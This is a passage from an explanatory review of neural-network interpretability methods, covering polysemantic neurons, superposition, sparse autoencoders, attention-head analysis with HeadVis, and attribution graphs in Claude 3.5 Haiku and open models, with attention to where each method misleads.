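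Ordinary training is unlikely to produce exactly this circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmanipulated InceptionV1. They compared its activations on a synthetic image for a class with those on photographs of the same class. The activations had little in common through much of the network and became similar only towards the end. An image made to visualise a late neuron can therefore activate it strongly through different intermediate processing than photographs do. Such an image may still be accurate, but viewers should check it against the neuron's response to real images.

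### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The real examples that activate a neuron are often unrelated to each other. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known case, an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and no short label fits it.

The leading explanation has been superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it in very small networks that compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then try to restore it:

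x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network gives two features a dimension each and ignores the other three when many features are active at once. When features are rarely active, it instead stores all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

A small calculation shows why rarity matters. The features are labelled A to E in order around the pentagon. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, and the others −0.81. The table uses b = −0.31 for every feature.

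| Active features | Scores for A, B, C, D, E before b | Output after b and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | A at 0.69 |
| A and C | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | B at 0.31 |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it at somewhat reduced strength. When A and C are active together, the network outputs B, which was not in the input, instead of A and C. A network can tolerate such errors if they are rare, and in exchange it stores more features than it has dimensions. Each of the two dimensions then responds to several features, which makes it polysemantic.

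Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is one possible cause of it. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains this distinction in detail. For example, two neurons could store two features, one along the direction (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Superposition also seems to be more common in some layers than in others. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* searched for more than 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many features through combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single higher-level property of the context.

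### Sparse autoencoders

If features lie along directions that don't coincide with neurons, a picture of single neurons will miss them. A sparse autoencoder tries to find these directions. It turns an activation h into a long list of feature activations f, and rebuilds h from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

A dictionary for the residual stream of GPT-2 small might have 24,576 features for 768 numbers. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at 1. Training minimises

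‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most feature activations to zero. Without it, the autoencoder could rebuild h from thousands of features at once, and none of them would have to be meaningful.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how active a feature is. Suppose h is exactly 2 units of one feature and λ is 0.4. The loss is then (2 − f)² + 0.4f, which is lowest at f = 1.8 rather than 2. Some newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations.

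Training an autoencoder also favours combined features, even if the model always handles their parts separately, and this distortion is harder to remove. If "red" and "ball" are perpendicular features, both with an activation of 1, representing them separately adds 2λ to the loss. A single "red ball" feature pointing between them has an activation of 1.41 and adds only 1.41λ. Keeping only the k largest activations also favours combined features, since each uses up one place instead of two. Barez and colleagues list related problems: features that never activate, duplicates, features that split or absorb one another, and dictionaries that change with the random seed.

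The reconstruction is also incomplete. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the residual stream at one layer with the output of a leading sparse autoencoder usually makes a language model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Researchers often report a more flattering number, the share of loss recovered. If a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with the layer set to zero, and 2.4 with the reconstruction, the share recovered is 95%. This share is high mainly because setting a whole layer to zero does so much damage. Nanda replied that converting losses into computing power is hard to do well, and that sparse autoencoders could be useful despite their errors. An autoencoder that misses much of the computation can still contain the feature a researcher needs.

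### A Neuronpedia feature page

Neuronpedia gives each feature in a dictionary its own page, and individual neurons can have one too. Some panels on the page show which inputs activate the feature, and others show how it affects the output.

The largest panel lists the passages with the highest activations and shades each token by how strongly the feature activates on it, so a reader can see whether the feature responds to one word, a phrase or a whole topic. These passages show only the extreme end of the distribution. If a feature is active on 100,000 tokens of the sample, the peak tokens of the top 20 passages are 0.02% of them. The page can also show passages from lower ranges of activation, where a label that seemed to fit the top passages often stops fitting. Visitors can type in their own text, which helps if the dataset contains no good counterexamples to the label.

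The activation histogram shows how often a feature activates at each strength, along with the share of all tokens on which it is active. A feature active on one token in 10,000 may well be specific, but one active on a third of all tokens almost certainly isn't, even if its top passages look coherent.

Two lists show the tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses. The tool computes them by multiplying the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does with a whole activation, so these lists are also more reliable for late layers. The lists can differ informatively from the passages. For example, a feature that activates on "Golden" may promote "Gate".

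An automatic label appears at the top of the page, a phrase that a language model wrote after reading some of the top passages. People read the label first, but it is the least reliable part of the page. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that single-pass labelling methods struggle with polysemantic neurons. Some pages include a score, which usually measures how well another model can use the label to predict where the feature is active. The difficulty of that test depends on the comparison texts. For example, the label "French text" would score well against random English passages even if the feature responds only to French recipes.

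The steering panel is the only one that intervenes in the model. It adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the residual stream as the model generates text, and displays the altered text next to the original. In 2024, Anthropic set a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum, and the model described itself as the bridge. Such extreme settings show what the direction can do to the output, but the feature may have a much subtler effect in ordinary text. Many features with convincing top passages have little visible effect when steered. In a May 2026 note, Goel, Kauvar and Turner reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering it will change the model's behaviour.

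### The BERT neuron illusion

The passages that activate a neuron most strongly come from a particular dataset, and changing the dataset can change the neuron's apparent meaning. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues demonstrated this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They took sentences from Quora questions, a question-answering dataset, Wikipedia and a collection of books. For each neuron, they looked for a pattern in the sentences from each source that activated it most strongly.

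A neuron often had a clear pattern in one dataset and a different, equally clear pattern in another. Someone who saw only one dataset's examples would have had no reason to doubt the pattern. Combinations of neurons gave the same result, so using other directions did not solve the problem.

Bolukbasi and colleagues pointed out that each dataset covers only a narrow part of English, and that sentences from the same dataset lie close together in BERT's activation space. The top ten sentences along almost any direction may therefore come from one small region and share a topic or a style. The pattern is real but local, so it is a mistake to treat it as the neuron's meaning everywhere. Showing top passages from several unrelated datasets side by side is an easy way to guard against this mistake, though it covers only the kinds of text that someone thought to include.

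### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

If a feature page shows what a model has learned, pages for a model that has learned nothing should look worse. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They randomised some copies completely and kept the trained input vectors for the tokens in others. They then had a language model label a sample of features from each autoencoder, and measured how well the labels predicted where the features were active.

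The trained and random models had similar scores in many settings and broadly similar results on the usual measures of reconstruction. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced the input vectors with fresh noise at every position, so that the same word never had the same vector twice. The features from this control scored much worse, so the scoring method does not rate all features highly.

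This control also suggests why the random models did so well. Random weights scramble a token's vector in much the same way each time, and the residual stream carries the original forward, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word "nature" even in an untrained model. The label "the word nature" is correct, but it describes the text rather than anything the model has learned.

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can fairly cite an older experiment that supports this reading. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues compared a trained one-layer model with a randomised version. Many features of the random model responded to single tokens, and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for the rest. In the trained model, they found many features that depended on context, such as one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. On this view, random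 and trained models have different kinds of features, and a score that is high for any predictable feature can't be used to tell them apart.

In a revised version of their paper, Heap and colleagues similarly conclude that a high average score does not guarantee that a dictionary has recovered anything the model learned to compute, and they recommend measuring how abstract the features are. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for routine comparisons with randomised networks, and points out that the difficult cases are effects that are large compared with chance but not compared with a random network. The result casts little doubt on features that depend on grammar, topic or reasoning, but it removes most of the value of statements such as "80% of our features are interpretable".

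### The return to neurons

Neurons have a clear advantage over dictionary features because they are parts of the model itself and involve no reconstruction error. Researchers had moved away from neurons because of discouraging results. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and in an OpenAI project the same year, about 1.7% of neurons could be interpreted by the most generous measure. Several studies in late 2026 argue that these results were misleading.

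In October 2026, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputed the evidence for superposition that *Zoom In* had helped establish. *Zoom In* had described a car feature that seemed to spread across a set of unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who had found this circuit with Olah, reported that no later neuron uses that combination. The incoherent neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 instead came from flaws in the architecture that made late layers overflow. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

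Cammarata also trained versions of the network that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. Under superposition, neurons in small networks should respond to unrelated things. Instead, they responded to broader categories. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds. This is good evidence about these image networks because the experiment varied the supposed cause.

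For language models the evidence is weaker. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron can have two unrelated jobs even if each pole has only one. The percentages also depend on which weak activations are included and on what counts as one job. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy" as training continued, and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata counts this as a single job with offshoots, but a stricter judge who saw only the neuron's final state could reasonably count two.

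In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the Jacobian lens to read the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream, rather than looking only at what activates it. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on seemingly unrelated prompts about a password cracker and the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. The neuron's automatic label, based on the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John.

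Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This suggests that much apparent polysemanticity comes from looking at the input side alone. The result is consistent with the old observation that neurons activate on unrelated inputs, but it is limited because the lens can recognise only concepts that its vocabulary covers. They also found that they usually had to switch off many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact distributed across many neurons can still be readable.

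Tigges and colleagues tested whether weak activations, which are the hardest to interpret, matter to the model. In the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they set the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on every token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. This partly answers the complaint that feature pages show only the strongest examples, since strong activations account for most of the effect in this model. Using their written descriptions, another model could judge with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would activate in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is easy. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and substituted activations predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage in the high-activation range. Some neurons were still genuinely polysemantic.

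*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply from inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

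Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons (21.5% instead of 37.9% in Gemma 3) but a larger number of them. The model that Tigges and colleagues used looks less sparse if the count includes the shared expert, which is active for every token. The share of active neurons kept is then about 18% instead of 7.8%. These counts show that a list of the neurons at work on one token would be far too long to read even if every neuron had a perfect label, but not that the neurons are hard to interpret. inneratom-ai has yet to publish a planned test of the 90% estimate.

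There is also evidence against using neurons to explain older networks. In the image classifier AlexNet, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components of the activations give more complete explanations than neurons and are easier to understand. If Cammarata is right about architecture, this result may not apply to newer designs.

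### Where feature dictionaries stand

Anthropic's researchers have not settled on one view. In a June 2026 note, Der, Kamath and Thompson called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and proposed a new version. In August, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) still described neurons as polysemantic and dictionary learning as a way to deal with polysemanticity.

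In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more weight on research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activations and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable results. Dictionaries matter less if nobody is aiming for a complete list of a model's features, but a change in priorities provides no new evidence that the features are wrong or that neurons are better.

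For practical uses, there are simpler alternatives to a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons by their top passages, their labels and the tokens they promote, without further training. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with them worked about as well as using trained methods.

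## What an attention head does across many texts

Attention heads, like neurons, can do different things in different texts, but a map from BertViz or a similar tool shows only one text. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that head 10.2 of GPT-2 small (layer 10, head 2) copies digits from earlier in a text, as in "Image 2/8" followed by "Image 5/8". It also predicts the strings of letters and digits that end some web addresses. When they removed each head in layer 10 in turn, removing 10.2 harmed performance the most on both tasks. A researcher who had studied only one of these tasks would probably have named the head after it. Kamath and colleagues name heads this way in their diagrams, but warn that they don't generally expect the names to hold beyond the prompt they studied.

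### Induction heads

The best-known kind of head is the induction head, which continues patterns that occurred earlier in a text. Suppose token B followed token A. When A appears again, the head attends to B and copies it, which makes the model more likely to predict B next. Nobody trains models to form such heads, so they are emergent in the first of the two senses.

The 2026 survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* describes the mechanism as a composition of two heads and credits Olsson and colleagues with discovering it. A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends from B to A and records at B's position that A came just before. The induction head's QK circuit then matches the current token, A, with that record, and its OV circuit copies B. A map of the induction head shows the line from A to B, but not the earlier step that made the match possible.

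Kamath and colleagues traced both steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, on a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt". Early heads attended from "Sally" to the first "Aunt" and marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt or uncle. Later heads attended from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because it is a name and partly because of this mark. When they removed the mark from the keys of these later heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the heads, and they suspect that other heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

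Induction heads also differ. GPT-2 small has two in layer 5, which Kissane and colleagues compared on sequences of random repeated tokens. When only one token matched, head 5.5 gave about 0.7 of its attention to the token that induction would copy, while head 5.1 gave it less than 0.3. When two or more tokens in a row matched, head 5.1 also gave it more than 0.7. A viewer who saw only a single map with a one-token match could therefore overlook head 5.1.

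### How HeadVis displays a head

HeadVis, which Anthropic published in May 2026, opens with a scatter plot in which each point is a head. Users choose the axes and colours from measures such as the head's layer, how widely it spreads its attention, and its induction score. The induction score is the average attention weight from a repeated token to the token that followed its earlier occurrence. Lin and Chanin, whose hosted version covers more than 36,000 heads, used it to pick out an induction head among the 192 heads of Qwen3.5-0.8B.

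Heads with extreme scores are often interpretable, but the choice of score strongly affects which heads a researcher finds. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked the heads of a vision-language model by how much attention they give to the image region a question is about. Two random halves of the data produced top-100 lists that shared 96 to 99 heads. But when they measured attention from different tokens, such as the question's tokens instead of only the prompt's last token, typically only 49 of the 100 heads stayed on the list.

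A score based on where heads attend can also miss heads that are necessary for the task. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) examines a published list of 100 "gaze heads", which researchers identified by where they attend while a model describes comic strips. The list includes 11 of the 16 heads that read the next panel, but none of the 16 heads involved in choosing the language of the answer.

After the user picks a head, HeadVis shows passages grouped by the head's largest attention weight in each, from the top tenth to the bottom. It leaves out the first token because an attention sink would otherwise dominate. Each token's colour shows its largest attention weight, and hovering over a token shows where that attention goes.

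Another view shows separate PCA plots of the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs where its output is largest. Separate clusters suggest that the head has several behaviours. Anthropic's researchers treat the plots as a source of hypotheses rather than a test, because two behaviours can look separate along directions that do not affect the attention score, or can be separable only in dimensions the plot omits.

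The most detailed view breaks an attention score into pairs of features, a method that Kamath and colleagues introduced. It writes the residual stream as a sum of dictionary features, where feature a has direction vₐ and activation fₐ, and substitutes this sum into the score formula, which gives one term for each pair:

score(i, j) = Σ fₐ(i) f_b(j) (vₐ M v_bᵀ) / √d + remaining terms

The sum covers every pair of features, with a at the query position i and b at the key position j. The remaining terms come from the dictionary's bias and its reconstruction error. If a has activation 2, b has activation 3, and the head's weights give the pair an interaction of 0.5 after division by √d, the pair contributes 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. OV attribution similarly splits the head's output into pairs of a feature at the attended token and a feature that the head writes at the query position.

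QK attribution explains a score, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of other tokens. If there are only two tokens, a score of 3 gives a weight of about 95% when the other token scores 0, but about 5% when it scores 6. HeadVis can show the pairs for each token, but the user has to work out which competing tokens matter.

### A head that matches rhymes

Anthropic's researchers applied HeadVis to four heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first looked like an ordinary induction head in some passages, but in a poem it attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", even though "gleam" had not appeared before.

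QK attribution explained the match. The strongest pair was a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit copied the line break, as it would in literal induction. This head differs from a literal induction head only in its matching, which is looser because it compares sounds instead of tokens.

This case would not count towards the induction score, which requires identical tokens. Other heads in the model match words across languages, opposites, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. Early layers mostly contain literal induction heads, while the looser ones tend to be in the middle layers.

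### A line-width head with three jobs

The second head came from Gurnee and colleagues' work on line breaks, where it helps compute line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that the head also joins the parts of split words and split years. In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret". The tokeniser cuts 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".

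These three behaviours accounted for most of the passages the researchers looked at, and they formed separate clusters in the PCA plots of queries, keys and outputs. The researchers coloured the points by simple rules about the tokens, without using the PCA. They are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. The clusters alone would be weaker evidence, because a head that did the same job on years and line breaks could still separate such different tokens.

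Neither the maps nor the attributions showed exactly when the head joins the parts of a year. The attributions paired a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits that follow, which suggested that the head would work for every year from 1000 to 1999. The researchers then ran one prompt with different years and found that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They don't explain this limit, and a single prompt can't show whether it is the same in other contexts. They could easily have missed it if they had only looked at more examples of the same kind.

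Gurnee and colleagues had earlier tested a prediction based on a similar observation. On a wider range of text, some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended instead to "@@", a marker in records of changes to code. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction of the next one. Most of the 180 other two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. The most disruptive strings were largely code symbols or separators, and many of these also drew attention away from the line break.

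### An answer-selection head

The third head was named in earlier work on multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct answer and copies its letter. None of its strongest examples in HeadVis were multiple-choice questions. Its attention maps were hard to read, as is typical of middle layers. Its queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud in PCA, but this doesn't show that the head has only one behaviour.

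QK attribution gave a more useful hint. Different features were active in a multiple-choice question, a sentiment task and a dialogue, but the query-key pairs had a similar form. The key feature marked some content as relevant, and the query feature indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind. The OV circuit always copied what was stored at the attended token.

The researchers also passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that were close to it afterwards. The closest ones marked other kinds of relevant content, although these features are almost perpendicular to one another in the residual stream. When the researchers ran the same check on the line-width head's years behaviour, they found only features about years.

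The researchers' best guess is that the answer-selection head does a single, general job, but they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and have no description of the job precise enough to test on other examples. The description "attends to relevant content" is so broad that it is hard to say what would count against it.

The line-width and answer-selection heads were named after narrow tasks, and neither name covers everything the head does. One also has unrelated functions, and the other probably has a broader version of the same function. Anthropic's researchers conclude that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour across all text. A name based on one task is therefore best treated as a hypothesis to test on passages chosen without that task in mind.

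### A head that attends to the odd one out

The fourth head attends mainly between places, people and sports teams, but the dataset examples didn't make clear which ones it connects. It attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. In sentences the researchers wrote themselves, it attended from "Madrid" to "Messi" rather than to "Modrić", who played for Real Madrid. It also attended from "Europe" to "Zambia", the only non-European country in the list.

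To test this pattern, they generated 185 sentences that list five cities and state that all are in a certain country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If the head's attention did not depend on which country each city is in, this would happen about 20% of the time.

The head's weights explain the result. The researchers computed a query for each country and a key for each city in short standard sentences, then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of foreign cities. In the residual stream, before the head applied its weights, countries and their own cities had a similarity of +0.17. The head therefore reverses the relationship, which lowers the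 scores of the country's own cities. Softmax converts these scores into shares of attention, so if four cities score −1 and the foreign one scores 0, the foreign city gets 40% of the attention and each of the others gets 15%.

This mechanism helped explain a puzzling case in the dataset. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". QK attribution showed that the strongest pair was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". The researchers then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other places:

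| Place in the text | Attention to "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries | 0.27 (median) |

The drop from 0.87 to 0.08 overstates the effect of matching the countries, because most other replacements also reduced attention considerably. Comparing 0.08 with 0.27 is fairer and still supports the explanation.

The researchers then investigated how a Zambian feature came to be on the word "a". The only earlier token related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. They ranked all heads by their attention from "a" to this name and found one in an earlier layer that attended to it. Its OV circuit wrote the same Zambian features at "a" that the later head's key weights respond to. When one head's output changes another head's keys in this way, it is called K-composition, and an attention map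 cannot show it.

The explanation covers only part of what the head does. Some of the head's strongest examples have nothing to do with places, and in others it attends between places in the same region with no odd one out.

### Heads as units of analysis

Polysemantic heads seem to be common. *Successor Heads* (2023) describes a head that mainly continues sequences such as numbered lists but also completes acronyms. Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten dictionary features most closely tied to each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and found only 14 heads whose features were all closely related. They estimate that about 90% of the heads do at least two jobs. That estimate may be too high, since the answer-selection head also uses seemingly unrelated features for what could be one job.

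A head can be polysemantic without superposition because it can write each behaviour along a different direction, so later layers can distinguish the behaviours from that head's output alone. A neuron always writes along one direction, so later layers need other neurons to tell its meanings apart. Anthropic's researchers suggest testing the line-width head more directly by building three separate heads, one for each behaviour, and checking that together they reproduce the original's output.

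One behaviour can also involve several heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into simple parts and examined what each does. The model's clearest previous-token head gave only about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and part of its weights directed attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks. When they removed one part of the query weights in that layer, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had strongly attended to them. A display of a single head would not show the shared part or its effect on the other heads.

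## Graphs of a computation from prompt to answer

Attribution graphs are meant to show how a model combines its parts to answer a particular prompt, which a page about one feature or one head does not. They show which features influenced other features and the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that most later work builds on.

### Building the graph

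The MLPs are the main obstacle, because their non-linear functions make it hard to work out how much one feature contributed to another in a later layer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute for them, called a cross-layer transcoder. It has a large dictionary of features, like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from that MLP's input instead of rebuilding its own input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

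a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a(ℓ) holds the feature activations, and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token.

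The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLPs, and its output often differs from the original model's. For each prompt, the researchers therefore record the gap between every MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction, and add it back as a constant error term. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original exactly, but this is not evidence that the transcoder is good, because the error terms would correct a bad one just as well.

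After these steps, each feature affects the input of later features linearly. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source, and w(s→t) adds up all routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 1.2 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.5 from a "state" feature and 0.3 from an error term. The total is 2.0, and if this is above the threshold, it is the activation of the "Texas" feature.

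Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the program has to prune the graph. It first converts each node's inputs into shares, ignoring their signs. In the example, "Dallas" supplies 60% of the input to "Texas". If "Texas" supplies half of the input to the answer "Austin", the influence of "Dallas" along this path is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The program scores each node by adding up its influence along all paths to the output. By default, it keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

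### What the analyst decides

The reader sees the prompt at the bottom, the answer at the top, and a web of nodes in between. Clicking on a node shows the texts that activate the feature and its strongest connections. How complicated the web looks depends on the pruning threshold, which Ameisen and colleagues describe as an arbitrary choice. They give these figures for one prompt, in which an 18-layer research model completes an acronym:

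| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs, weighted by importance, that comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from error terms or deleted nodes.

Analysts then label the features and group similar ones into supernodes. In a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter matters for the acronym, so analysts group them together. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic grouping methods, but none handled every case they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this manual work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the graphs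 to a model that also takes images as input, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

Labels can be wrong even for simple features. In addition problems, the researchers could check a label by plotting the feature's activation for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that a feature they had labelled as representing sums ending in 5 was actually for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. Few other topics allow such a complete check.

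The simplified diagrams in publications leave out still more, including necessary but uninteresting features, such as those indicating that a prompt is about mathematics. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these diagrams explain. The scores for the full graph therefore don't apply to the diagram most readers see.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether the model first identifies Texas or has memorised the answer.

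In the graph, features for Dallas activate a group of Texas features. Features for the word "capital" activate another group, which promotes naming a capital. Both groups feed into "say Austin" features, which raise the score of "Austin". A direct edge also connects the Dallas features to the "say Austin" features, so the model appears to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The researchers fixed their labels and groups before testing them in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model answered with something other than a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", the model answered "Sacramento".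 Replacements that were not US states also worked, but some had to be applied more strongly.

The swap is the best evidence here because the graph predicted a specific new answer. Some of the other results were almost guaranteed by the method. To change a feature that writes to many layers, the researchers hold the MLP outputs at altered values up to a chosen layer. Effects on later features and on the answer can show that the graph is wrong, but direct effects on features within that range cannot, because they follow from the same arithmetic as the graph. The researchers also often had to set features to a negative multiple of their normal activation because setting them to zero had too little effect. They suspect this is because their interventions capture the mechanisms only in part.

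A single prompt can show that the two-step route exists, but not how often the model uses it. The later J-lens experiments are better evidence of frequency, because their swaps covered 50 two-step questions.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku, which predicts one word at a time, to write a rhyming couplet by choosing the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

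The graph for "rabbit" instead led back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also appeared in the graph for "like", an earlier word in the line, where they promoted words of comparison. This suggests that the model had a candidate ending before it began the line and wrote the line to reach it. Nobody directly trained Haiku to do this, so the planning is emergent in the first of the two senses.

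Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line leading to "habit". In another test, suppressing both words and adding a feature for "green", at one token at a time, affected the last word only when done at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the "rabbit" or "green" feature there made the line end in that word in 70% of cases. This is good evidence that the model can use a plan, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder lacks some of the features or the model doesn't always plan.

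Results from open models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that steering towards a family of rhymes at the line break works in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. Both models have a feature for words that rhyme with "night". Gemma's is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, where a rhyme is still to come, but not after the second. Llama's does not show this difference. In both models, the activations are therefore consistent with the steering results.

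*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a circuit that becomes interpretable only in larger models. Near the end of the second line, certain features make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it has to match. This involves less planning than Haiku seems to do, because the model retrieves the sound when most of the line is already written. The circuit alone doesn't show that the model chose a word in advance.

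In such cases, *Where's the Plan?* (2026) counts a position as a causally active planning site only if replacing its activation redirects the rhyme, even if a probe can decode the coming rhyme from it. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looks for features that write a rhyming word, instead of tracing back from a completed one, and notes that this can reveal a plan only if those features carry the plan. A negative result would therefore be weak evidence against planning.

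### How much the graphs miss

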